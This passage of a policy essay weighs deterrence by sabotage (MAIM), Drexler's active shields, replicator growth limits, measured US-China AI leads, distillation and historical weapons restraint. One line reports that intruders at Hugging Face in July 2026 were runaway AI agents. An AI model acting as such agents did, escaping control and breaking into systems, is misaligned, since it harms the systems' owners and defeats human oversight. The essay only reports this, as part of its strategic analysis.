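Hendrycks and Khoja accept most of these differences but deny that they are faults. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, which do not wait for Iran to attack. MAIM needs no second strike, and it does not matter much whether the victim can identify the saboteur, because the project has stopped either way.

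The last row of the table is harder to explain away. Hendrycks and Khoja quote an earlier RAND critique, by Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Mazarr, which points out that stopping a project costs a state about as much as having a rival destroy it. Suppose that success is worth *V* to a state, that failing after an attack costs it *K* more than never starting, and that sabotage works with probability *s*. Starting the project is worthwhile as long as

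*s* < *V*/(*V* + *K*)

If *V* is 100 and *K* is only 10, because sabotage just wastes the rival's money, sabotage has to succeed about 91 per cent of the time to deter anyone. If *K* is 1,000, because the response is nuclear war, a chance of just over 9 per cent is enough. A threat to sabotage computers therefore has to be much more certain to work than a nuclear threat.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM is useful even if it does not stop a determined rival. Having to spend heavily on protection would slow the rival down, and by ignoring several warnings it would reveal how far it meant to go. Other states could then consider harsher measures. This is reasonable, but the plan would raise *K* mainly by threatening a larger war, so it relies on the danger it was supposed to reduce.

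The risk of a larger war might also frighten the saboteur more than the racer. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might accept some risk of American domination rather than risk nuclear retaliation. Mazarr doubts that either country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja's strategy does not require destroying every target, since spoiling one critical training run might delay the racer by months, but the saboteur would need to know which run is critical.

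### Seeing the right thing in time

Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) focuses on this problem. Spies can count chips and photograph data centres, but hardware is a poor guide to progress if a better algorithm can do the same work with less of it. Senior American officials, for example, said that DeepSeek-R1 had surprised them. Hardware can also suggest more progress than there is. China might buy chips for an ordinary cloud computing service, and Washington might mistake the purchase for part of a race to superintelligence.

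Even good intelligence would produce many false alarms if real bids for dominance were rare. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a rival is making one this year. Spies recognise 90 per cent of real bids, but they also mistake innocent work for a bid 10 per cent of the time. Only about a third of their alarms would be real, so a state that acted on every alarm would usually be attacking an innocent project. If it waits for better evidence, it may act too late. Arnold adds that each side knows the other faces the same choice, so each has a reason to attack before fear drives the other to do so.

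Hendrycks and Khoja reasonably answer that any race to superintelligence would have these problems. A government with poor intelligence that was terrified of losing might attack even without a published theory of deterrence, and talking beforehand could prevent some mistakes. But MAIM would also make governments more tolerant of attacks on superintelligence projects, as Hendrycks and Khoja want, and a leader acting on a false alarm would then find such an attack easier to justify.

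Critics also ask where the threshold lies. Wildeford and Delaney call this a "salami slicing problem": a state can approach superintelligence in steps too small to justify a war. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a threat need not be precise. Courts enforce rules that require people to be "reasonable", and nobody has brought down the American power grid with a cyberattack, even though the United States has not said exactly how it would respond. But everyone can agree afterwards that a blackout happened, whereas two governments could inspect the same laboratory and disagree about whether its researchers were still directing the work.

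Mazarr thinks the threshold may never come. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small advances, earlier in some fields than in others, with years between a discovery and its military use. Wildeford and Delaney are also sceptical of a sudden jump. In IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney notes that a week's lead would not bring supremacy, because supremacy depends on the gap in abilities. If progress is gradual, a state has less need to sabotage its rival and loses less by slowing down. *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (Lonergan, 2025) treats MAIM as an example of the hype about how military AI will affect deterrence.

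Slower progress is not necessarily safer. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a 2025 collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous time may be before artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most human mental work. Governments can easily miscalculate when nobody knows how close a rival is, so a faster and more open race might be more stable. This is an argument against slowing down in secret, but a state that slowed down and let its rival see the evidence would reduce that uncertainty.

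### Should a data centre be easy to destroy?

Mazarr proposes replacing MAIM with "Resilient Equilibrium". The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects and would watch each other closely. The United States would keep investing to avoid falling far behind, and it would disperse, hide and fortify its AI facilities. It would also prepare power stations, hospitals and other services to keep working through an attack. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, offer a similar plan, intended to avoid disaster whatever course the race takes rather than to win it or slow it down.

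The two camps disagree about whether to fortify data centres. Mazarr would do so to remove the temptation to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja would leave them exposed, because a rival that is about to lose its ability to stop a project may panic while the defences are still under construction.

Who is right depends largely on how suddenly AI could change the balance of power. If a lead takes several years to translate into military strength, a rival has time to catch up, and fortifying data centres removes an easy target without threatening anyone's survival. If recursive self-improvement could decide the contest in a few months, a fortified data centre looks like preparation for conquest. Nobody knows which is true, and Mueller stresses in his chapter of the collection that leaders will act on what they believe. He also doubts that China's leaders see the race in the way MAIM requires. They might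 be content to let the Americans develop the technology first, then copy it and put it to better use. Sabotage would then only deprive them of something to copy.

Mueller sorts the ways of preventing an attack into denial (making it likely to fail), punishment (threatening to retaliate) and reassurance (making peace more attractive). Punishment works poorly against secret sabotage, because the victim may not know whom to punish, or even whether a state was responsible. Hugging Face's intruders in July 2026 turned out to be runaway AI agents, and a government in its position might have blamed a rival.

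### Has a state disarmed if it can still stop its rival?

Drexler called local suppression disarmament because he expected the democracies to have no way to counter whoever went ahead. A state that slows its own AI work gives up the chance to win the race, but if it can still cripple a rival's project, it can stop anyone else from winning and so has not disarmed in his sense.

A state that holds back may not be able to deter its rival for long, because the quieter kinds of sabotage depend on keeping up with the rival's technology. Hackers with last year's AI may be unable to get into a laboratory that this year's AI defends. Missiles do not depend on having the latest AI, but they are much more likely to start a war. A state that pauses for six months might therefore keep its whole range of responses, while one that renounces advanced AI for ten years might have no option between a diplomatic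 protest and an air strike. Its rival might then reasonably doubt that it would do anything.

The state would also keep its nuclear weapons. James Fearon, a political scientist who contributed to the same collection, argues that AGI would not make them obsolete. The defender could use decoys, move its launchers at random and keep its command computers off any network. An attacker could not test a disarming strike in advance, and failure would mean annihilation. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop a bomb hidden on a merchant ship. Fearon concludes that conquering a nuclear power with properly arranged forces would be extremely difficult, however good the attacker's AI.

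If Fearon is right, neither the United States nor China would be disarming by slowing down, though either might lose ground in places that matter less to it than survival. He gives a Chinese attack on Taiwan as a case where better targeting could help. Countries without nuclear weapons are more exposed, and so are those whose allies might not risk a nuclear war for them. AGI could also help small groups make biological weapons, which the threat of nuclear retaliation would do little to prevent.

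Sabotage would work much less well against assemblers than against advanced AI. A data centre covers acres and uses as much power as a city, but Drexler imagined sealed assembler laboratories the size of a thumb. A saboteur who destroyed 99 of 100 laboratories would achieve little, because the last one could rebuild the rest. This helps to explain why Drexler relied on defence.

### Drexler's active shields

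Drexler compares his active shields to white blood cells. Small machines spread through the environment would look for dangerous replicators and destroy them. They have to be active because a wall can keep out only the threats its builders expected, and a replicator may have an intelligent designer who has studied the defence and is looking for a way around it.

Drexler's best reason for thinking a defence against replicators possible is that bodies already fight off bacteria, which multiply quickly, yet most infections don't kill. He also suggests that engineers could practise by setting replicators against defenders inside sealed laboratories, running both sides of a miniature arms race until they found a defence that reliably won. He had in mind the computer program Eurisko, which Douglas Lenat had used to design winning fleets for a war game.

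The comparison with bodies offers limited reassurance. The human species survives new diseases partly because the people with the weakest resistance die and the others have children, but there is only one Earth, so a shield would have to work the first time. It would also have to act quickly. If a replicator copied itself every 15 minutes, as in Gubrud's example, a shield that detected it after five hours would face about a million machines, rising to about a trillion after ten hours. Shortages of energy and materials would slow the growth in practice, but a defender could hardly rely on them.

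Drexler concedes that the attacker still has the easier job, because the defender has to deal with every replicator design that works, while the attacker needs only one to cause a disaster. He therefore wanted the leading force to finish its shields while it still had a military advantage. Engineers could finish them sooner by designing and simulating them before anyone could build an assembler, but an attacker could use the same software to design a weapon.

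Hendrycks and colleagues are pessimistic about defence in general. They think AI often favours the attacker, and they cite the failure of the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's programme to shield the United States from nuclear missiles. Fearon is more hopeful about ordinary warfare, because improved sensors and weapons also threaten attacking troops as they cross open ground. Drexler's shield has to solve a harder problem than defence in ordinary warfare, because replicators released in advance would not have to cross any ground.

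### Can a shield threaten nobody?

Drexler also claimed that engineers could build an active shield that was useless for attack, so even a rival would have no reason to fear it. Some defences meet this standard. According to the Foresight Institute's *Defend Against Physical Threats*, the United States unconditionally offered other nuclear powers its methods of preventing a rogue launch. Better safeguards on one country's missiles make every other country safer. Vaccines and repairs to widely used software also pose no threat to outsiders.

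A missile shield is harder to make harmless. Its builders could use interceptors that burn up in the atmosphere and so could never hit a city. But a country with a perfect shield could launch its own missiles without fearing retaliation, so its rival would lose its deterrent without being attacked. The shield is harmless only if both countries get one at about the same time, or if the shielded country has no other weapons.

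A shield against replicators is even more worrying, because it would have to monitor nearly everything and be able to destroy machines anywhere. Since harmless and hostile assemblers might differ only in their instructions, the shield could not rely on a simple physical limit such as the range of an interceptor. It would need rules about which machines to destroy, and whoever could change those rules could turn it against a rival's factories. Rivals would therefore need to know exactly what was inside it. To address this problem, Drexler distinguished four levels of knowledge about a device.

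The Foresight Institute promotes this idea but acknowledges in its chapter "the great fear that an active shield is itself a permanent military takeover". Drexler's claim may be true for particular defences, but it is doubtful for the active shield, the defence he most wanted.

### Many shields that watch each other

The Foresight chapter addresses two dangers. Cheap weapons may let a handful of people kill millions, but a world government strong enough to prevent this would attract people who wanted to seize it, and if it failed, the whole world would fail with it. It proposes many separate shields, owned by different parties, that monitor each other as well as the laboratories. If one shield began to attack, the others would combine to stop it.

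A shared defence system requires a fairly even distribution of power. If five states each control a fifth of the system, four can overpower any one that misbehaves. If one state controls 60 per cent, the other four cannot stop it. Even with equal shares, three states could conspire against the other two. The chapter acknowledges that the United States and China would have to give up considerable military power for this to work, but it does not explain why they would agree.

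Its answer to the problem of surveillance is more developed. A bomb-sniffing dog reacts to explosives and reveals nothing else about what is in a suitcase. A monitoring system could likewise keep its records encrypted and alert people only when it found something on an agreed list. William Binney, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, built a prototype called ThinThread that would have decrypted a person's data only after a judge found probable cause. The agency cancelled it and eventually adopted a system without those protections. Engineers can therefore build privacy protections into surveillance, but an agency may choose not to use them.

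Deployment would be the most dangerous moment. If every power has a finished design, each may fear that another will switch on its shield first and use it to stop the others from following. The Foresight writers want all parties to deploy together, but concede that they have "no simple answer to this problem". Rivals would have to agree to start simultaneously, and each would need some assurance that the others were not starting early. Working shared defences could make a treaty less fragile, but the rivals would still have to trust each other long enough to build them.

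### How Drexler's view changed

Drexler has since moved away from the idea of a single leading force. His 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence* describes advanced AI as a large collection of services that each do a limited job, rather than as one mind with goals of its own. He argues that a world prepared with security systems as capable as any attacker need not fall to a hostile superintelligence built later. He keeps his 1986 idea of finishing the defences first, but the defenders no longer have to belong to whichever alliance won the race.

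He has also become more hopeful about cooperation. In talks on what he calls "Paretotopian" goals, he argues that AI could make everyone so much richer that fighting over shares would make little sense. (A Pareto improvement benefits someone and harms nobody.) Suppose two states each have half of the world's wealth, AI will multiply the total by 100, and each state values every doubling of its wealth equally. If they share the gains equally, each becomes 100 times richer. If one tries to take everything, assume it becomes 200 times richer if it succeeds and keeps only its original wealth if it fails. The attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above ln 100/ln 200, or about 87 per cent.

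The prospect of shared wealth makes restraint attractive only to governments that already feel reasonably secure. A state that becomes 100 times richer is no safer if its rival can conquer it, which is the danger Drexler warned about in 1986. He therefore links wealth to security in his newsletter, *AI Prospects*, where he argues that rivals could use AI to develop defences that each side can verify. Those defences do not exist yet, so a state that slows down now would have to depend on the weapons it already has.

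## Would the first to succeed gain a decisive lead?

A state that relies on its existing weapons is safe only if no rival can suddenly make them useless. Drexler thought a rival with fast replicators or advanced AI could do so. He wrote that in the past a country could fall several years behind in technology and still keep a rough military balance, but that with these technologies "a lag of a single day could be fatal". If he was right, almost any halt by one side is disarmament, but a state has room to slow down if it could still defend itself after falling months behind.

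### A day of doublings

Drexler imagined a replicator of about a billion atoms that places a million atoms a second and so copies itself in 1,000 seconds. One machine working alone would make 36 copies in ten hours, but if every copy also copied itself, there would be about 68 billion machines. After a day and 86 doublings, there would be about 8 × 10<sup>25</sup>, while a rival that started a day later would have only one.

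The arithmetic is correct, but no factory could copy itself that fast. If the atoms are mostly carbon, the day's copies would weigh about 1.5 million tonnes. Building them would release about 100 megajoules of heat per kilogram, according to the estimate used in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000). The last doubling would build half of the total in less than 17 minutes. It would release heat at more than six times the rate of world energy use in 1998, based on the figure in *Nanomedicine, Volume I* (Freitas, 1999).

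The power supply therefore limits how fast production can grow. At 100 megajoules a kilogram, a one-gigawatt power station could power the production of about 860 tonnes of new hardware a day, however quickly the machines could copy themselves. The stock of hardware then grows by the same amount each day instead of doubling, and a head start matters less as time passes. If two states have equal power supplies and one starts a day earlier, it has twice as much hardware as its rival two days after it starts, but only 11 per cent more after ten. A one-day lead would be decisive only if the leader attacked almost at once.

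A state could escape this limit for a while by having its machines build solar panels to power more machines. But in sunlight that delivers 200 watts per square metre, a panel weighing one kilogram per square metre needs nearly six days of unbroken sunshine to collect enough energy to build another. Lighter panels would double in number faster, but they would be very unlikely to do so every 1,000 seconds.

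A shortage of materials could also slow replication. Freitas found that sulphur was the scarcest ingredient in the designs he examined, and that a replicator gathering it from its surroundings might take up to 41 times as long to copy itself. At that rate, replicators would double in number twice a day instead of 86 times. A government could reduce this delay by stockpiling sulphur. Freitas and Merkle add that machines wear out, and that their owner will eventually want them to make other things instead of copies of themselves.

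Freitas was studying a different danger, grey goo, in which replicators consume the biosphere. If they copied themselves every 100 seconds and heat were no problem, they could finish in about two hours. If they had to keep the Earth's average surface temperature below 27°C, they would have to slow down once they weighed about 50 million tonnes. The last 17 or so doublings would then take about seven months, which would give defenders time to notice and respond. Peter McCluskey objected that replicators could cut plants and animals into small pieces instead, which would be just as deadly and produce much less heat. This is a good objection to Freitas's timetable, but it doesn't apply to a state that wants an arsenal, because the state has to build the weapons completely and get rid of all the heat.

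These limits weaken Drexler's claim about a single day, but the danger remains. If small drones weigh a kilogram each, a factory that makes 860 tonnes a day using the output of one power station could make 860,000 drones a day. Ferguson says that Ukraine makes and uses 10,000 to 20,000 a day. A country six months behind a rival with such a factory could be in desperate trouble.

The factory also needs designs. Drexler expected companies and governments to design machines years in advance and test them in simulations, so that the first assembler would quickly turn a backlog of designs into hardware. A follower with equally good designs ready would lose only a month of production if its assembler arrived a month late, but one that had neglected design could be years behind. Drexler thought AI could make this difference enormous, because software that did engineering a million times faster than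 people would do a million years' work in one year. That assumes simulations can replace nearly all physical tests, which faster software would not speed up.

### Gubrud's doubts

Gubrud expected several powers to develop assemblers within a few years of each other. In *Nanotechnology and International Security* he gave another reason to doubt that the leading power could dominate everyone else: nuclear weapons would still deter an attack until the new machines were very refined. He also doubted that politicians would have the nerve to attack a large nuclear arsenal. He thought the leaders of a democracy would hesitate to attack even a big country with no nuclear weapons left, unless it had provoked them.

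Near-simultaneous arrival keeps the peace only if the gap is shorter than the time the leader needs to build and prepare its forces. A few years is a small gap for ordinary weapons, but a very long one if a factory can produce an arsenal in days. His case against a decisive lead therefore depends mostly on nuclear deterrence.

Gubrud conceded that a large enough lead could overcome deterrence. Devices the size of tiny insects might creep into a rival's missile bases and disable the weapons at a set time. Assemblers could dig deep shelters for a whole population in days, which would make retaliation less frightening. The rival could respond by hiding its warheads better and building more of them. Gubrud estimated that China or India could build tens of thousands of warheads within a decade using existing technology, but a leader only a few years ahead might act before they had finished. A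 state that chose to hold back from assemblers would therefore have to strengthen its nuclear forces before a rival succeeded.

Gubrud considered such a large lead implausible. But he thought fear of it was the most compelling reason to expect an arms race, which is why he wanted treaties.

### Four years with the only bomb

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from July 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949, but it did not use this monopoly to impose its will on Moscow. Communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and that June Soviet forces blockaded West Berlin. President Truman supplied the city by air. He also sent bombers to Britain as a warning, but did not threaten to destroy Soviet cities. Some people outside the government wanted him to go further, including the British philosopher Bertrand Russell, who argued for threatening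 war to make the Soviet Union accept international control of atomic weapons.

This supports Gubrud's view of democratic leaders, but it is a poor test of whether a lead in assemblers would be decisive. The United States had only nine bombs in 1946 and about 50 in 1948, too few to be sure of defeating the Soviet Union, whose army could have overrun much of Western Europe in the meantime. An assembler factory would remove such a shortage of weapons, and Drexler expected the new technologies, unlike the bomb, to help govern conquered territory too. The monopoly therefore shows that a government may hesitate when victory would be slow, bloody and uncertain. We don't know what Truman would have done with an easy and bloodless way to disarm Stalin, and we know even less about what Stalin would have done in Truman's place.

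Restraint was also easier because the Americans expected their monopoly to last longer than it did. In 1948 their intelligence analysts thought the most likely date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953. But spies had given Soviet scientists a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet device was nearly a copy. Gubrud notes that throughout the 1950s American forces stood ready to make a massive first strike if a major war looked inevitable, even after the Soviet Union could retaliate.

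### How far ahead the AI leaders are

Nobody has built an assembler, so nobody leads in that field, but we can roughly measure leads in AI. One method is to combine the results of many tests and see how long ago American models were as good as the best Chinese models are now. *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, from the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, reports that the research group Epoch AI measured an average lag of about seven months. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts it at six and a half. The latest comparison is in Ahmed (2026), *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, published on 27 November. It puts GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu, six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and warns that the gap could grow to nine.

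Epoch measures the lead using the dates when companies release models to the public. American companies often wait months to release their strongest models, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk therefore adds about two months, which brings its estimate of the American lead to about nine months.

Other reports compare scores instead of dates, and they make the gap look much smaller. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence, a research firm, found Chinese models 6 per cent behind in June 2026, compared with 9 per cent in May and an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, reported a gap of about 3 per cent. Yet on an index that Ahmed cites, Opus 5.5 scores 65 and GLM-5.3 only 47, which is 28 per cent lower.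 Percentages depend heavily on the test. When both countries' models answer nearly every question correctly, the difference in scores shrinks even if the follower is as many months behind as before.

The leading American companies are closer to each other. On 7 September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were tied on the index of Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models. By the end of the month, a new Anthropic model was five points ahead.

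To compare these leads with Drexler's day, we need to know how quickly AI improves. METR, an American organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, in the time a skilled person would need for them. The UK AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), found that this length was doubling about every 4.2 months for tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time. A follower that is *g* months behind, when the doubling time is *T* months, can handle tasks shorter by a factor of 2<sup>*g*/*T*</sup>:

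| Follower's lag | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 times shorter | 2 times shorter |
| 4 months | 2 times shorter | 16 times shorter |
| 7 months | 3.4 times shorter | 128 times shorter |
| 13 months | 9.5 times shorter | about 8,200 times shorter |

Two companies four months apart are therefore one doubling apart at today's pace, and China is a little less than two doublings behind the United States. In Drexler's example, a one-day lag is 86 doublings, or 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> machines against one. A model that can do a day's work is clearly better than a rival that can do two hours' work, but that advantage is far smaller. METR also warns that its tests become unreliable for tasks longer than 16 hours, which the best models can already do, so nobody can be sure that the trend has continued.

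### Could a small lead grow?

If every doubling takes four months, a follower that is four months behind stays one doubling behind forever. People who expect an intelligence explosion think the doublings will get faster.

Suppose the length of tasks an AI can handle doubles in four months, and each later doubling takes 20 per cent less time than the one before. A follower that takes exactly the same steps four months late is one doubling behind after four months, about three behind after 16 months, and more than seven behind after 19 months. By then the leader can handle tasks about 150 times as long as the follower can, though the follower is still only four months late. The doublings would become infinitely fast after 20 months, so something would have to slow them down first. Whether the leader's advantage is large or overwhelming depends on how far it gets before they slow.

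The supply of chips would probably limit the speed of AI research, because researchers need them to run experiments and train new systems. Any work that people still do would also limit it. If AI does a share *f* of the work instantly and the rest takes as long as before, research goes 1/(1 − *f*) times as fast, so AI would have to do 90 per cent of the work to make research ten times as fast.

Anthropic reported in September 2026, in a post on measuring the pace of AI development, that its AI system Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Even if Claude did that share instantly, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. The rise in six months is more striking than the level, although Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built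 an "automated research intern", which can complete well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, although people still choose what to study.

Other evidence points to slower change. More than half of OpenAI's successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human help, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026). In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. On Epoch's combined index, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, with no clear acceleration in 2026. AI has therefore taken over much of the work of research but has not yet made the whole process visibly faster.

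This evidence describes the present better than it rules out a sudden change. A company that automated research might keep the system to itself, and its rivals would not see the gap widen until the company released something. If they did see it, they might resort to sabotage.

### Chips, copying and theft

The United States restricts sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Chinese companies have got around these controls by smuggling chips and renting computers abroad, and Ahmed reports that the US government is now tightening the rules on renting. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that the leading American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, even when rented computers are included.

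The institute estimates that a sixteen-fold computing advantage alone should put the Americans about 13 months ahead. That is four doublings, so each doubling adds roughly three and a quarter months. If leaks in the controls cut the advantage to eightfold, the lead from computing would shrink to just under ten months, and if tighter controls raised it to 32-fold, the lead would grow to just over 16. Very large changes in the supply of chips therefore produce fairly modest changes in the lead.

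Ferguson considers the export controls a failure, partly because American and European companies undermined them. The controls have clearly failed to stop China from building excellent models. But a sixteen-fold difference in computing power is hard to dismiss, and 80,000 Hours argues that Chinese AI still depends heavily on American chips.

The measured lead is only about half of 13 months because followers learn from the leader. In distillation, a company sends huge numbers of questions to a rival's model and trains its own on the answers. The institute estimates that distillation reduces China's lag by about six and a half months. Anthropic has accused the Chinese company Alibaba of collecting 151 million exchanges with Claude in a single campaign. Followers can also read about methods that have worked, and buy training material for much less a few months after the leader did.

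American companies are trying to stop this. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning, and Anthropic says its early results show distillers collecting 90 to 99 per cent less data. If these defences last, the lead could grow towards 13 months even if progress in the United States doesn't speed up. But resellers offer access to Claude through foreign accounts, and a model that writes software on a customer's computer has to show the customer each action it takes. Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around its safeguards.

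Theft of the model would wipe out a lead in quality much faster, just as theft helped end the American nuclear monopoly. A trained model is a set of files, so a thief who copied them would not have to repeat the research. But the thief would still be short of chips. A leader with 16 times as much computing power can run 16 times as many copies of the same model, or let each copy work longer. Theft therefore matters more if one excellent system can decide the contest than if winning depends on running millions of them.

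Open release makes such theft unnecessary. Most Chinese companies let anyone download their best models, so any government with enough chips can use AI that is about seven months behind the best public American models. This makes it harder for the United States or China to dominate everyone else. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, also points out that America has three leading developers while China has dozens of strong followers. If each of a dozen companies had an independent one-in-ten chance of matching a breakthrough within six months, there would be a 72 per cent chance that at least one would succeed. In practice they all face the same chip shortage, so their failures would often coincide.

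### What would make an AI lead decisive?

The country with the best AI models does not necessarily have the best armed forces, because drone factories and combat data matter too. Ferguson expects Chinese manufacturers to produce 8 to 15 million drones in 2026, far more than American manufacturers will. But China has not fought a war since 1979 and has much less combat data than the United States or Ukraine. A seven-month lead in AI models could easily matter less than either of these differences.

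Zilan Qian, a researcher at the institute GovAI, asked people in Washington how large a lead over China the United States would need before it could comfortably slow down. Qian reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that nobody had a clear answer. The range of policies meant to hold China back suggested to Qian that the implicit answer was "the larger, the better".

Nuclear weapons give a more definite test of whether a lead would let one great power impose its will on another. Suppose a rival has 300 warheads, and an attacker with superior AI has a 99 per cent chance of disabling each one before launch. On average three would survive, and the chance of stopping them all would be about 5 per cent. To raise that chance to 90 per cent, the attacker would need a success rate of 99.965 per cent against each warhead, without ever having tested the attack. A seven-month lead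 in today's AI is very unlikely to provide that success rate. A year in which AI research ran ten times as fast might, and so might a year as the only power with working assemblers.

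## What rivals did when one side held back

Drexler expects that when one country forgoes a powerful technology, others will keep developing it and benefit, while supporters of restraint hope that at least some will hold back too. Governments have held back from particular weapons often enough since 1945 to provide some evidence of how rivals respond. Nearly all of it concerns nuclear and biological weapons, and most of it comes from the rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union.

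### Biological weapons

The case closest to Drexler's fears began on 25 November 1969, when President Nixon unconditionally renounced biological weapons. The United States would get rid of its stocks and do only defensive research, and he hoped other nations would follow.

Nixon could give up biological weapons without losing much military strength. Bidgood and Revill (2026) explain in *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* that his scientific advisers thought germs acted slowly, deteriorated in storage and had little use on the battlefield. The United States also had a large nuclear arsenal, and Nixon's order, published by the U.S. State Department as *National Security Decision Memorandum 35*, kept chemical weapons for retaliation.

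The Soviet Union publicly followed the United States' lead. It stopped insisting on a single treaty for chemical and biological weapons, and in August 1971 the two governments released identical drafts of what became the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. But according to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, the Central Committee secretly approved a massive expansion of the Soviet programme at the end of 1971, a few months before the country signed the convention. The programme eventually included 40 to 50 research and production facilities. In one project, described in the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, scientists tried to hide a virus inside a bacterium, so that the antibiotic that killed the bacterium would release the virus.

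Most of what we know comes from scientists who defected or later gave interviews. They worked in the civilian half of the programme and did not attend the meetings where leaders made the decisions. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed, but Russia has since resumed denying it, and the documents remain secret. American intelligence on the programme was poor throughout the 1970s.

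Soviet leaders may not have believed Nixon. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, reports that the weapons scientists he and Milton Leitenberg interviewed had all attended KGB briefings about a continuing American programme. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister toured former American germ-weapons buildings and complained that the visit was superficial. Soviet leaders may also have seen an opportunity, since secret germ weapons, which an enemy could not prepare for, would have been valuable in a war with the United States or China. Biologists who wanted money for genetic engineering also found that promising a weapon was the best way to get it.

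Better proof of American restraint might have prevented the decision if the Soviets made it out of distrust, but it would have made cheating more attractive if they were exploiting an opportunity. Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence had enough evidence to know that the American programme had ended, which suggests that distrust was not the whole explanation.

The United States had also given the Soviet Union a reason for distrust by running a disinformation campaign in the late 1960s that falsely implied the Americans had a secret germ-weapons programme. Leitenberg and Zilinskas call this "a horrendous mistake" in their history of the Soviet programme, and the Federation of American Scientists summarises their view that it may have strengthened Soviet suspicions. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* concludes from interviews with former Politburo staff and others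 that the campaign made no difference to the decision. Whether or not it did, a government that wants its rival to believe in its restraint should not spread disinformation that suggests the opposite.

For about two decades after Nixon renounced germ weapons, the United States had none, while the Soviet Union built the largest germ weapons programme in history. NATO countries would have been badly prepared for an attack. The United States even helped the Soviet programme by declassifying its old research, and one Soviet bomblet closely resembled an American design. But no attack came, and the United States could have answered one with nuclear weapons. Nixon failed to change what the Soviet military did, but he did not disarm his country in Drexler's sense.

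### The hydrogen bomb

The United States considered not developing the hydrogen bomb, but went ahead. After the first Soviet atomic test, in August 1949, a committee of scientists led by J. Robert Oppenheimer unanimously advised against a crash programme. Two members, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted to invite other countries to join a pledge not to build the weapon. They thought the United States could probably detect a test by anyone who broke the pledge, and could respond with the atomic bombs it already had.

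*The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975), by the physicist Herbert York, describes both sides' arguments. Opponents of the bomb said the United States could not persuade others to forgo it without forgoing it first. Supporters replied that the Soviet Union would not show similar restraint and would start a secret programme. President Truman sided with the supporters on 31 January 1950. Four days earlier, Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked on the American atomic bomb, had confessed in writing to spying for the Soviet Union. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025), the case definitely influenced Truman's order for an all-out programme six weeks later.

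The supporters were probably right about Soviet intentions. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb and later became a dissident, wrote in his *Memoirs* (1990) that Stalin would have gone ahead whatever the Americans did. He thought Soviet leaders would have seen an American halt as a trick or a sign of weakness. This is an informed guess, since Sakharov was a young physicist in 1949 and had no part in such decisions. But the dates support him, as he had joined a group working on a hydrogen bomb in June 1948, more than a year before the American debate, according to the American Institute of Physics' *From Graduate Studies to Bomb Design*.

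American restraint would not necessarily have been dangerous. The device the Soviets tested in August 1953 yielded about 400 kilotons, less than the 500 kilotons of an ordinary atomic bomb the United States had already tested. Rotblat's claim in *Dr Strangelove vs St Sakharov* (2002) that the Soviets "were not behind" in this race is true only if we count the 1953 device. They first tested a bomb of the more powerful American type in November 1955, three years after the United States did. In 1953 the United States had more than a thousand atomic bombs, roughly ten times as many as the Soviet Union, so it could have waited for a Soviet test and still deterred an attack while it caught up. *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* concludes for similar reasons that Oppenheimer's committee was basically correct.

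So a state can have time to wait even if its rival will not reciprocate. How much time depends on how capable its existing weapons are, and American weapons were very capable in 1950.

### Pauses in nuclear testing

In March 1958 the Soviet Union finished a series of nuclear tests and announced that it would stop if others did. The United States and Britain kept testing until the end of October, when treaty talks opened in Geneva. The Soviet Union had resumed by then, but all three had stopped by early November.

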